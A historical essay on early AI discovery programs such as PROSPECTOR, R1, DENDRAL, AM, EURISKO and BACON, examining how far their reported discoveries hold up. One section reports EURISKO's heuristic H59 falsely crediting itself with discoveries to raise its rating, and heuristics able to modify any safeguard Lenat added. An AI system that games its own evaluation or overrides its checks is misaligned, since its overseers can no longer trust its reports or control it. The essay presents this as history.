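The most famous discovery by an expert system was a deposit of molybdenum, a metal used to harden steel. PROSPECTOR, the program that found it, was built at SRI International, a research institute in California. It represented each type of ore deposit as a network of inference rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978, *PROSPECTOR*). A geologist described a site, and the program worked out how well the description matched each type.

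Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of a deposit by a factor that a specialist had estimated. Suppose the starting chance is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the geologist reports a mineral that is 20 times as common at deposits as elsewhere, the odds become 20 to 99, a chance of 17%. A second sign with a factor of 10 raises them to 200 to 99, or 67%. This follows probability theory if the two signs are independent. If they tend to occur together whether or not there is a deposit, 67% is too high.

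The discovery claim dates from 1982, when Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart published *Recognition of a Hidden Mineral Deposit by an Artificial Intelligence Program* in *Science*. The site was Mount Tolman in Washington State, which companies had already explored and geologists knew contained molybdenum. The program combined a specialist's model of this type of deposit with field data from the earlier exploration to map where ore was likely. The map marked promising ground that the earlier work had not tested, and drilling results that were not among the program's data then showed ore there.

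This was a proper test, because the program could have been wrong. It showed that the program could extend a partly explored deposit, given a good model and good field data, but nobody had tried it on unexplored land. The test also covered only one site, and little has been published about other trials. Hollister (1983), in *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, reports that the program indicated the richest zone at the Island Copper deposit in British Columbia and at every other deposit tested. But Island Copper was already a working mine, so people knew where the richest zone was, and a perfect record on known deposits is weak evidence of how often the program would mislead someone at a new one.

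Later versions of the story leave most of this out. The *PROSPECTOR* entry in *Terms from Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook's online glossary, describes the program as a Stanford system that was "instrumental in discovering" a deposit worth 100 million dollars in 1984. The paper had appeared two years earlier, and the program came from SRI, which had separated from Stanford in 1970. The 100 million dollar figure is the strangest part, because no one has ever mined the deposit. The mining project stopped when the price of molybdenum collapsed in the early 1980s.

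### R1 at Digital Equipment

Expert systems made much more money from routine work than from discovery. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest computer makers, let customers order parts in many combinations, so someone had to check that each order included every necessary cable and board and that everything fitted in the cabinets. R1, a program that John McDermott began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, did this with if-then rules taken from DEC's technicians.

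*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes figures from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, and by 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use. DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

R1 was therefore far from typical. DuPont's systems saved an average of 100,000 dollars each, one four-hundredth of what R1 saved. The savings were real in both cases, but R1 was the best result in the field, so DuPont's average was a much better guide for anyone planning an ordinary expert system in 1986.

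The savings also had to cover upkeep. R1 had fewer than 1,000 rules in 1980. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had grown to about 6,200, and that roughly half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. One rule's conclusion can trigger another rule, so each change might break something elsewhere. By then the program was getting harder to change, and DEC was developing a new method for organising its rules.

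A good rule in DENDRAL stayed good because the way molecules break in a mass spectrometer doesn't change, but DEC's expert system needed constant updates because the company's catalogue kept changing. The system saved DEC 40 million dollars a year, so the company could easily afford a team to maintain it. At a company whose system saved only 100,000 dollars a year, the savings would hardly cover one full-time specialist.

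Acquiring the rules was also difficult. Much of what experts know is judgement that they have never put into words. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, observe that experts find it harder to state their knowledge as rules than to provide examples from which an algorithm can generalise. Meta-DENDRAL had learned from examples a decade before the boom, but it needed a precise notation and a supply of reliable data. Most companies had neither, so they went on interviewing experts. Douglas Lenat later took the same approach much further with Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand.

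### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would converse in ordinary language, translate, and reason over large stores of knowledge. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck responded in 1983 with *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth, that Japan had understood this first, and that the United States risked losing its lead in computing unless it mounted a national effort of its own. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, they also faulted the AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s for believing that a program that played great chess would reveal the principles of all intelligence.

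Governments and companies took these claims seriously. The United States formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Britain restored research funding it had cut in the 1970s. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The Japanese project wound down in 1992. It had built working parallel computers designed for logical inference, and it gave its software away, but it had not built machines that could hold a conversation or translate well. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that there was little demand for specialized ones. Japan did not take the lead in software, and the book's warning about who would dominate computing was wrong. Its broader idea about knowledge and wealth is too vague to judge.

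Machines eventually did what the project had promised. Good automatic translation became common in the second half of the 2010s, and programs that could converse on almost any subject followed in the early 2020s, about 25 to 30 years after the deadline. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was late by a similar amount. As with chess, the forecasters had expected a different method from the one that worked. The systems learned from huge amounts of text instead of relying on knowledge that people had entered as rules.

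Muehlhauser thinks the 1980s were mostly not another case of researchers predicting human-level AI too early. He finds that the enthusiasm was about useful, narrow programs. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from computer power and had little to do with expert systems. So it seems fairest to judge the decade by whether expert systems became as useful as their promoters expected.

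The sceptics did well on that question. According to a 1984 *Fortune* article, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank thought expert systems rested on techniques about 20 years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. The article predicted that these systems would outperform human experts in applications that were "very specialized and very few". That year the researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that excessive expectations might end in an "AI Winter". The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many of the companies closed over the next few years. The sceptics gave no dates or probabilities, so their forecasts cannot be given Brier scores, but they identified the right problem while sales were still growing.

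### Why one success did not spread

Lindsay and colleagues correctly called DENDRAL an existence proof that a program can interpret data and form hypotheses. They also believed that researchers could automate many other scientific problems "along the same lines", but this is much more doubtful, for a reason found in their own paper.

DENDRAL depended on a generator that could list every possible answer. The authors write that most applications have no such generator and that inventing one may take considerable intellectual effort. Chemistry was unusually well suited to this approach, because for many purposes a molecule is a set of points joined by lines. No one knows how to list every possible theory of what causes a disease. Each new field therefore needed its own notation, generator and willing experts, along with thousands of hours of the experts' time, and very little of the work on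 one field made the next one easier. The approach produced a series of separate programs, each about as narrow as the first.

Coley and colleagues propose several questions for judging how autonomous a discovery is, and DENDRAL does poorly on most of them. People set its narrow goal, chose the experiments and carried them out. DENDRAL's makers did some preliminary work on having the program suggest the next measurement, but the finished system gave chemists little help with that. DENDRAL does well on the question of whether the search is better than trying every possibility, because its constraints ruled out most candidates before the program built them. It was useful for one step of research, going from data to candidate explanations.

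### The defenders' case

King makes the strongest argument for DENDRAL's importance, calling it the "founding masterwork" of machine discovery. He traces several themes of present-day AI for science back to it: writing scientific knowledge in a formal language, searching large spaces of hypotheses, and producing conclusions that people can read. Lindsay and colleagues add that computational chemists built pieces of DENDRAL into their own software, and that drug companies search their compound collections with the kind of structure matching it used.

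How chemists read mass spectra today supports part of this. They usually start by comparing the spectrum with a library of measured ones, a method that Lindsay and colleagues thought already handled most of the easy cases. If that fails, software can take candidate molecules from large databases and score each against the spectrum. MetFrag, a widely used program from 2010, simulates breaking each candidate's bonds and checks how many of the measured peaks the pieces explain. DENDRAL's later versions did almost the same thing using what its makers called the half-order theory, which let nearly any bond break, subject to a few limits. Exhaustive generators are also still available. Surge, a free program released in 2022, lists all the structures that fit a formula, as Lederberg's algorithm was designed to do.

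The handwritten rules have fared much worse. Newer programs such as CSI:FingerID learn the relation between spectra and structures from thousands of measured examples, and some neural networks propose a structure directly from the spectrum. These programs are closer to Meta-DENDRAL than to DENDRAL, although a neural network's weights are not readable as Meta-DENDRAL's rules were. King's history describes the same change across chemistry and biology in the 1990s and 2000s, when statistical methods replaced hand-built heuristics.

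The link between DENDRAL and today's AI scientists is weaker. King's robot Adam represented its knowledge and hypotheses in formal logic, much as DENDRAL's successors would have. But the systems built on language models since 2023 get their chemistry from text, which avoids the daily work with a chemist to write down knowledge that made expert systems expensive. They share DENDRAL's basic plan of proposing candidates and then testing them, but computer scientists would very probably have arrived at that plan anyway, since the Logic Theorist already worked by search.

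## AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished AM, a program he had built to invent its own concepts. DENDRAL, by contrast, could search only among structures that its designers had given it a way to represent. AM started from simple ideas about sets and lists and had no particular answer to find. Lenat's thesis committee included Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum of the DENDRAL project and Allen Newell, one of the designers of the Logic Theorist.

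Lenat (1976) reported that AM started with sets and reached numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture in about an hour of computing. His next program, EURISKO, won a national wargaming tournament two years in a row. Lenat printed long logs and described his own part fairly openly, so readers can see where he stepped in.

### How AM worked

AM kept a record for each concept, with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalisations and a number for its worth. It began with 115 concepts, such as "set", "union" and "equality", and most of their slots were blank. AM only filled in and checked slots, which sometimes meant creating records for new concepts.

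AM defined each concept with a small Lisp program that tested whether an object was an example of it. The test for "set of sets" checked that the object was a set and that every member of it was a set. AM could turn this into a test for lists of lists by replacing "set" with "list". It could then create a record for the new concept and look for objects that passed the test.

Lenat wrote 242 heuristics to steer this process. Under one of them, AM tried to generalise any concept that had very few examples. Under another, if some but not most examples of one concept also belonged to a second, AM opened a record for the overlap. Each heuristic that proposed a task attached a reason with a numerical rating. AM kept the proposed tasks in a ranked list, the agenda, and always carried out the top one. The ranking followed a formula:

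priority ∝ √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the rating of one reason, and A, F and C are the worth of the action type, the slot and the concept. Reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 combine to 245, so a single reason rated 400 counts for more than three whose ratings add up to 400.

AM's results depended far more on the concepts Lenat gave it at the start than on how he tuned its numerical ratings. When he reset the worth of every starting concept to 200, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long. Making it choose at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. But when he removed the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers.

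### From lists to Goldbach's conjecture

AM's path to numbers began when it looked for pairs of equal objects and found hardly any, which triggered a heuristic for loosening the test of equality. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Without the condition on first elements, any two lists of the same length pass. AM produced this test, "same size", along with one that compares only first elements and a few useless ones.

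An operation called CANONIZE then took the strict test and the loose test and searched for a way f of rewriting objects so that:

same-size(x, y) holds exactly when equal(f(x), f(y)) holds

AM replaced every element with the symbol T, so a list of three things became (T T T). It created a record for these collections of T's, which Lenat named "Numbers". Merging (T T) with (T T T) gives (T T T T T), so the operation that merged collections now did addition.

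The rest of the path, in what Lenat called perhaps AM's best run, looked like this:

| Tasks | What AM did | What Lenat supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 41–44 | Loosened equality to "same size" and rewrote lists as T's | The name "Numbers" |
| 45–47 | Restricted merging to collections of T's | The name "Add2" |
| 57 | Replaced each element of one collection with a copy of another and merged the copies | The name "TIMES" |
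| 141–146 | Reversed multiplication to factor numbers, and listed their divisors | Faster algorithms for both |
| 149–161 | Grouped numbers by how many divisors they have | The name "Primes" for those with two |
| 177–181 | Found that each number it tried factors into primes in only one way | The name "unique factorization" |
| 188–198 | Found that even numbers can be split into two primes | The name "Goldbach's conjecture" |

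AM treated a name as a label, so a new name did not change what the program did next. Lenat (1983) later wrote in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that AM and EURISKO had large blocks of code for choosing names but often had to ask a person for better ones. The names in the table are correct, since collections of T's behave like whole numbers under these operations, but they can lead a reader to assume too much about AM. The program had no concept of proof, and it never mastered remainders or "greater than", which a student would need to get much further with primes.

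In the printed session, AM predicted that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". When Lenat asked why, it gave the reason that primes come from division and the conjecture is about addition. This judgement came from a heuristic that Lenat had written, although it looks like mathematical taste and mathematicians would mostly agree with it. When AM defined a concept by taking extreme cases of an operation, the heuristic attached a note that conjectures linking the concept to that operation were likely to be useful. Primes were defined this way from division, but Goldbach's conjecture links them to addition.

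Lenat also helped AM a little more than he reported. His thesis states that AM received no help from the user in its best run, but the log of that run shows that he provided good algorithms for square roots, factoring and divisors when AM prompted him for them. The algorithms made the program faster without determining which concepts it would find, though a run could last only until its memory ran out.

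### How much of the output was good

Lenat reported AM's total output, including its failures, which few makers of such programs did. AM defined about 200 new concepts. He judged about 130 acceptable, about two dozen of those significant, and 60 or 70 "real losers". One was an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a third thing. AM also spent time composing the operation of composition with itself, until Lenat added a heuristic to stop it. He counted two moments of real insight and about forty of "stupid misdirection".

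Lenat did the grading, though, and he counted a concept as significant partly because mathematicians already used it. Rediscovery raises a worse problem here than it did for the Logic Theorist. Lenat describes collecting heuristics by taking known discoveries and working backwards to rules that could have led to them. His first example is a rule to look at the inputs that an operation maps to extreme values, which he illustrates with the prime numbers. A program that has this rule and can count divisors needs few further steps to reach primes.

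AM produced two ideas that were new to Lenat. The first was to study numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM defined these numbers and found a pattern in their prime factors, and Lenat worked out a small theory by hand. He then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had published both the definition and the pattern in 1915. The second idea, which Lenat called cute, was a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture: any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees (with 0 and 1 also allowed).

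AM's performance got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. A run ended when memory ran out after a few hundred tasks, but by then the program was already producing little of value. Lenat concluded that the heuristics had been written for sets and simple operations and that number theory needed its own, but AM could not invent good heuristics for exploring the concepts it created.

### The dispute over CANONIZE

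In his thesis, Lenat said he had not considered it fair to include a heuristic that could guide the program in only one situation. Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who had rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO, reported in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that CANONIZE was such a heuristic and that AM had used it only once, for the step to numbers. CANONIZE appears by name in one of the 256 tasks Lenat listed.

Haase thinks this outcome was inevitable. CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of resemblance between lists, such as having the same elements in a different order. Its output was a row of identical T's, which had no structure left for it to work on. It also gave AM one sample object for each size, whereas a mathematician would want the class of all collections of that size. Lenat connected the sample objects to those classes when he chose the name.

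Haase praised other heuristics that AM had used repeatedly, and he didn't conclude that AM was a fraud. These heuristics included the one that opens a record for an overlap and one that restricts an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs, and they took AM from numbers to primes and Goldbach's conjecture. So the thesis had good evidence that general heuristics could explore arithmetic, but very little that they could reach it from set theory.

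Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a broader critique in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1984. Drawing on Lenat's thesis, they argued that the written accounts of AM did not match the program. The accounts described a simple cycle of gathering relevant heuristics and running them, but details in the thesis suggested a good deal of special-purpose code, especially for the step where AM arrived at numbers. Some heuristics sounded precise in English but did not explain the difficult part. Ritchie and Hanna's larger complaint was that in AI research an impressive performance could take the place of a clear explanation of what had produced it, which left other researchers nothing solid to build on.

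Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same journal that the English summaries had left out programming detail for readability, and that this did not undermine the results. This reply is only partly satisfying, since readers could not tell which details mattered. But Lenat and Brown also gave a new account of why AM had worked, which conceded more than the critics had asked for.

Lenat had already given this account in *EURISKO* in 1983. AM was really exploring small Lisp programs. Because John McCarthy had based Lisp on mathematical logic, many useful mathematical ideas are very short programs in it, and a small change to one often gives another useful idea. For example, a single deletion turns equality into "same size". Lenat wrote that, seen this way, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". The account also explains AM's decline, because its definitions grew from a couple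 of lines to half a page as it went on, and a random edit to half a page of code usually gives nonsense.

Removing AM's heuristics and seeing what the Lisp edits produced alone would have tested how much credit belonged to the heuristics and how much to Lisp. Nobody could run this experiment because AM, unlike DENDRAL, had no separate generator and would have had nothing to do without heuristics. Lenat suggested in his thesis that someone rebuild AM with a generator to test this.

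Haase's own program, CYRANO, addressed a different weakness. Its version of CANONIZE produced real classes, such as the class of all lists with five elements, so the program could apply the same operation to its results. He hoped this would take it from whole numbers to remainders and fractions. In 1987 CYRANO was unfinished, and Haase said it had not yet got far enough to show how to discard bad abstractions.

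### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat first tried to fix AM by treating heuristics as one more kind of concept and letting the program edit them too. He wrote that "time after time, the results were terrible". A heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, each of which might be more than a page of Lisp, and edits that had worked on a two-line definition of a set ruined code of that length.

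Lenat took about six years to find the solution. In EURISKO he split each heuristic into dozens of small slots with fixed purposes, such as a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant or a final message to print. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce useful rules again.

EURISKO had often used one heuristic successfully, so it once tried to generalise it by changing an AND to an OR in the heuristic's test for relevance. The new version passed the test far more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition. It recorded how each rule performed, and that one survived.

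### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO became famous through the board game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules run to more than a hundred pages. The battles need little skill, so the better design usually wins. Lenat entered the national tournament at the Origins games convention in July 1981. No one connected with the program, including Lenat, had played the game or seen it played.

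He typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and had concluded that about twenty such giants were best. Most of the human entrants brought something similar. EURISKO then repeated a cycle:

1. Change the fleet, within the rules.
2. Simulate a battle between two fleets.
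3. Compare the winner with the loser and propose rules that would favour the winning design.
4. Check those rules against earlier battles, and use the survivors to restrict later changes.

The changes were random at first, but patterns soon appeared. More ships were better, and so were smaller ships with more armour. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, a journalist's account, describes how the value of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 once it was clear that ships could carry enough armour to withstand them.

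EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Seventy-five were slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost five of its own 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. EURISKO's first opponent fought to the end. The second did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot, and later ones gave up within a round or two.

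A few ships had special purposes. In one simulation, a tiny, fast lifeboat that the enemy could never hit had been the only survivor on its side, and EURISKO made a design rule from this result. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that, if he were losing, he could put only this ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it and start again, as many times as he liked.

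### Who won?

Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, enough time for between 2,600 and 39,000 simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, about a hundred times in all. He deleted heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He says that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, and that he recognised the significance of the rest.

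The 60/40 split is an impression and not a measurement. Testing it would have required running EURISKO for the same time from the same starting fleet with nobody deleting anything, and Lenat did not report doing this.

Most of the program's findings were loopholes in the rules. When a ship lost crew to enemy fire, the rules cut its crew to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit cut the crew to 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that the findings probably had little to do with real naval design. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, since human players tended to build fleets that would make sense at sea.

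A fleet similar to EURISKO's, but less extreme, came second, which is the detail people most often leave out. Lenat mentions this fleet in half a sentence and doesn't say who designed it. If a human player did so without such a program, as seems likely, then a person who read the rules carefully could have found the basic idea. EURISKO's advantage was that it took the idea further.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs that made the lifeboat nearly worthless. EURISKO won again with the opposite kind of fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armour. I'd weigh this win more heavily than the first because one general rule from 1981, to choose values that are nearly but not quite extreme, carried over.

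Later accounts have added details to the tournament story. According to a LessWrong wiki page, the organisers changed the rules a week before the 1982 event and later threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered again. In his own paper, which the journal received a month after the second win, Lenat mentions no threat and looks forward to the 1983 tournament, so any warning probably came later. In the blog post *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist trying to establish the facts complains that the episode is "drifting into the legend and folklore territory". The 1981 win is better documented, since Lenat cites a report on it in a Traveller magazine from that year.

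### Mathematics and chips

EURISKO did less well at mathematics. Lenat gave it about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory, with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 242 had done. After about 500 hours it had considered another thousand concepts. The program rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who reviewed them agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot.

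One concept in five was interesting, and about one in a hundred was a good heuristic, the kind of result Lenat had built EURISKO to find. One of the eleven good heuristics was that if you will need the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. This is sensible advice, but it isn't specific to mathematics. Lenat wrote that "sadly" the program found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians had already found what there was to find in these fields, or that he had represented the knowledge too rigidly. EURISKO did not get past the point where AM had stalled.

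Lenat was much more pleased with EURISKO's work on computer chips. He and James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, used it to look for devices that engineers could stack in three dimensions. The search took roughly ten times as long as the fleet design, and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. The best find was a small, symmetrical device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. Lenat reported that it had become the basic building block of the group's designs.

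Gibbons contributed a lot to EURISKO's device. He decided that the program was working at too low a level, with individual regions of semiconductor, and had it work with paths of conduction instead. He also expected to find a way to build whatever looked promising. With K. F. Lee he had already published, in 1980, a stacked circuit in which one gate controlled two transistors. No manufacturer is known to have adopted EURISKO's device. Chipmakers did eventually stack memory cells and transistors, but the main obstacle was developing the manufacturing processes, which took decades, rather than thinking of a compact layout.

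### The heuristic that took the credit

EURISKO rated its heuristics from 0 to 1,000 according to how useful they had been. One of the first that it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had contributed nothing.

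Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking. It was hard to prevent because EURISKO's heuristics could modify any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally barred them from modifying a small part of the program. In another case, EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting every machine-written heuristic. EURISKO happened to delete that one early on, which ended the problem.

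H59 is also a reason to be careful with the mathematics figures. The 200 "interesting" concepts had passed the program's own ratings before any person looked at them. People later agreed with those ratings, which makes it unlikely that the ratings were as empty as H59's, but those people had not looked at the other 800 concepts.

### Cyc

Haase wrote in 1987 that AM had seemed to put super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. The nearest successors were more modest and much less famous than AM. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, produced conjectures about graphs that mathematicians thought worth proving or refuting. Simon Colton's HR, from the late 1990s, invented the class of numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors, though two mathematicians turned out to have defined it a few years earlier.

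Lenat decided that his programs had run out of knowledge. For each new field, he had to type in concepts and starting heuristics by hand, as he had with the 146 for Traveller. In 1984 he joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and started Cyc, a database of common sense originally meant to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would take about 350 person-years. It took well over a thousand, and the work continued until his death in August 2023, producing millions of hand-written facts and rules. Cyc found some commercial and government customers but never led to a new EURISKO.

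In his 2008 *AI Magazine* article *The Voice of the Turtle*, Lenat wrote that AM and EURISKO had mostly been using up the potential he had stored in their starting concepts and heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna had suspected something similar, but Lenat drew a different lesson. He thought the programs needed far more knowledge before they could learn much by themselves.

Whether machines can invent basic concepts is still in dispute. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, use AM's most famous step as their test. They ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics, if shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, would come up with "number" and go on using it. They say that no current system would. AM did reach something like numbers from lists, but only with the help of an operation that had no other use. The new code in OpenAI's Unique Games proof came after Cao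 and Yang's July 2026 paper, but it doesn't settle the question because it was constructed for a problem people had already posed. The test is hard to run on a language model because almost any large collection of text is full of numbers.

### The recovered code

For four decades hardly anyone could check Lenat's accounts against the programs. He kept EURISKO's code to himself, and in later years he said he had no copy of either program. In November 2023 a programmer who goes by White_Flame reread Lenat's thesis, which invites readers to "steal AM" and lists the names of its files. A search for those names led to a public archive of old Stanford computer files. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's files had been there behind a password until Lenat died that August.

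Another programmer then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in a modern version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat had used. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, provides the files and instructions, so anyone with some patience can now start the program. According to the repository *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, one of AM's main files is much newer than the others and may not match them. The repository includes no report of a successful run.

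The rerun shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, which some people had come to doubt, and that the surviving code is complete enough to load and run. It does not show that EURISKO can design a winning fleet from Lenat's starting point, or rediscover the chip device, without a person reviewing its heuristics every 12 hours. Nobody appears to have published a test of either. The code would also let someone count how many heuristics serve only one purpose, which Ritchie and Hanna had to guess from the thesis. For AM, the most useful experiment would be to run it many times with small changes to its starting concepts and count how often it reaches the concept of numbers.

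## BACON and the rediscovery of known laws

BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s at Carnegie Mellon University, was designed for a narrower task than AM, finding the formula behind a table of measurements. Langley named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted scientists to build general laws from observations. Over about ten years, he, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed several versions of the program, which rediscovered laws named after Kepler, Ohm, Coulomb, Snell and Black, all of them already in textbooks.

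### Finding the constant

Three rules did most of the work, as Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, explain:

- If X rises as Y rises, define the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
- If X rises as Y falls, define the product XY and examine its values.
- If X is nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

BACON treated each new ratio or product exactly like a measured column, so it could apply the rules again to the result.

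By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. In the table below, D is the distance, with the Earth's set at 1, and P is the length of the year in Earth years. The distances are the ones the group gave the version called BACON.3, as Heeffer reprints them in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods are modern values.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
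|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.177 | 0.852 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.199 | 11.862 | 0.438 | 2.279 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program defines D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P.
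3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P².
4. The last column varies by half a percent, so the program proposes that D³/P² is constant.

BACON's user decided how much variation counted as "nearly constant". The group suggested that a loose setting would reproduce the wrong laws that scientists sometimes accepted before finding the right ones.

### A number for mercury

Black's law gives the final temperature of a mixture of two substances. BACON.4 could hold most of the quantities fixed, vary one, find a simple law, and then study how the constants in that law changed as it varied the next quantity. This method handled the masses and starting temperatures, but the substances were identified by names such as "water" and "mercury", which cannot go into a formula.

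Suppose the first liquid is a kilogram of water, mixed with a kilogram of a second liquid. Warming the second liquid by one degree raises the final temperature by 0.50 degrees if it is water, 0.31 if it is alcohol and 0.03 if it is mercury. BACON.4 used differences of this kind to calculate a number for each substance. At first this was circular, since a number chosen to fit some measurements will always fit them. The program then changed the first liquid and found that the same numbers still gave a simple law. This could have failed, so it shows that the numbers describe a property of the substances, which physicists call specific heat.

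The most impressive thing BACON did was to introduce specific heat, because nobody had put a column for it in the table. Langley and Żytkow note that the user supplied the variables and the values to try, and that BACON.4 ran through every combination without adjusting its experiments to its results. It also could not tell where a law stops holding, as Black's law does when one of the liquids freezes. Żytkow's later program FAHRENHEIT looked for such limits by moving a variable in doubling steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halving the gap to locate the boundary.

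### What the group claimed

Most of the claims in the group's 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*, are about how people make discoveries, and they extend the group's earlier argument that discovery is ordinary search. The group guessed, without data, that scientists spend 1 to 10 percent of their time finding laws in measurements, so it was not presenting BACON as an automated scientist. King likewise thinks BACON mattered because it broke one part of discovery into explicit steps, and that the old laws it rediscovered only demonstrated this.

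But the group sometimes claimed more. The book says that its processes "actually make scientific discoveries". A 1989 announcement of a talk by Simon, quoted in a newsgroup post by Robinson (1989), listed BACON with Meta-DENDRAL, AM and EURISKO among programs able to make discoveries at a "non-trivial (professional) level". One reader answered, "I don't believe this". Meta-DENDRAL arguably belongs on that list because its steroid rules were new, but BACON's laws were all already known. The philosopher Paul Thagard reviewed the book more cautiously in *Computerized Creativity*, putting the word "discover" in quotation marks. The stronger claim therefore came at least partly from Simon's side, not only from people who misread the book.

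### Who made the table?

The first version, BACON.1, found Kepler's law in data for three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The authors said that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer, a historian and philosopher of science at Ghent University, objects that the numbers fit infinitely many other formulas, including

P = (11D² + 85D − 36) / 60

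and that BACON.1 reached Kepler's because its rules were set up to find it. For three points he is right. For the real planets the objection is much weaker, because his formula gives Mercury a year of less than zero, and BACON.3 had Mercury in its data.

The data for the sine law of refraction are harder to defend. When light passes from one substance to another, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction keep a constant ratio. BACON.4 had no rule for trigonometry, so the group told it to examine the sines. Three of the nine rows in the table they gave it contain a sine greater than 1, which is impossible for a real angle. Those values can't be measurements, and they match the result of dividing the other sine by the constant that BACON.4 then found. A later version, BACON.5, worked from the side lengths of triangles and had to form the ratio itself, but Heeffer points out that somebody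 still chose the right sides.

That choice had been the hard part historically. Kepler tested eleven ratios between lines in his own diagram of refraction and rejected them all. Better data might not have helped him. The standard measurements came from Ptolemy's *Optics*, and Heeffer found that Ptolemy's angles for light entering water follow a different formula perfectly:

r = (33n − n²) / 4

The table gives the angle in the water for every ten degrees of angle in the air. Someone had apparently smoothed it so that each increase in the water angle was half a degree smaller than the one before. When the angle in the air is 80 degrees, the table's angle in the water is more than two degrees off the true value. A program that looked for the best fit to these data would have found the wrong law.

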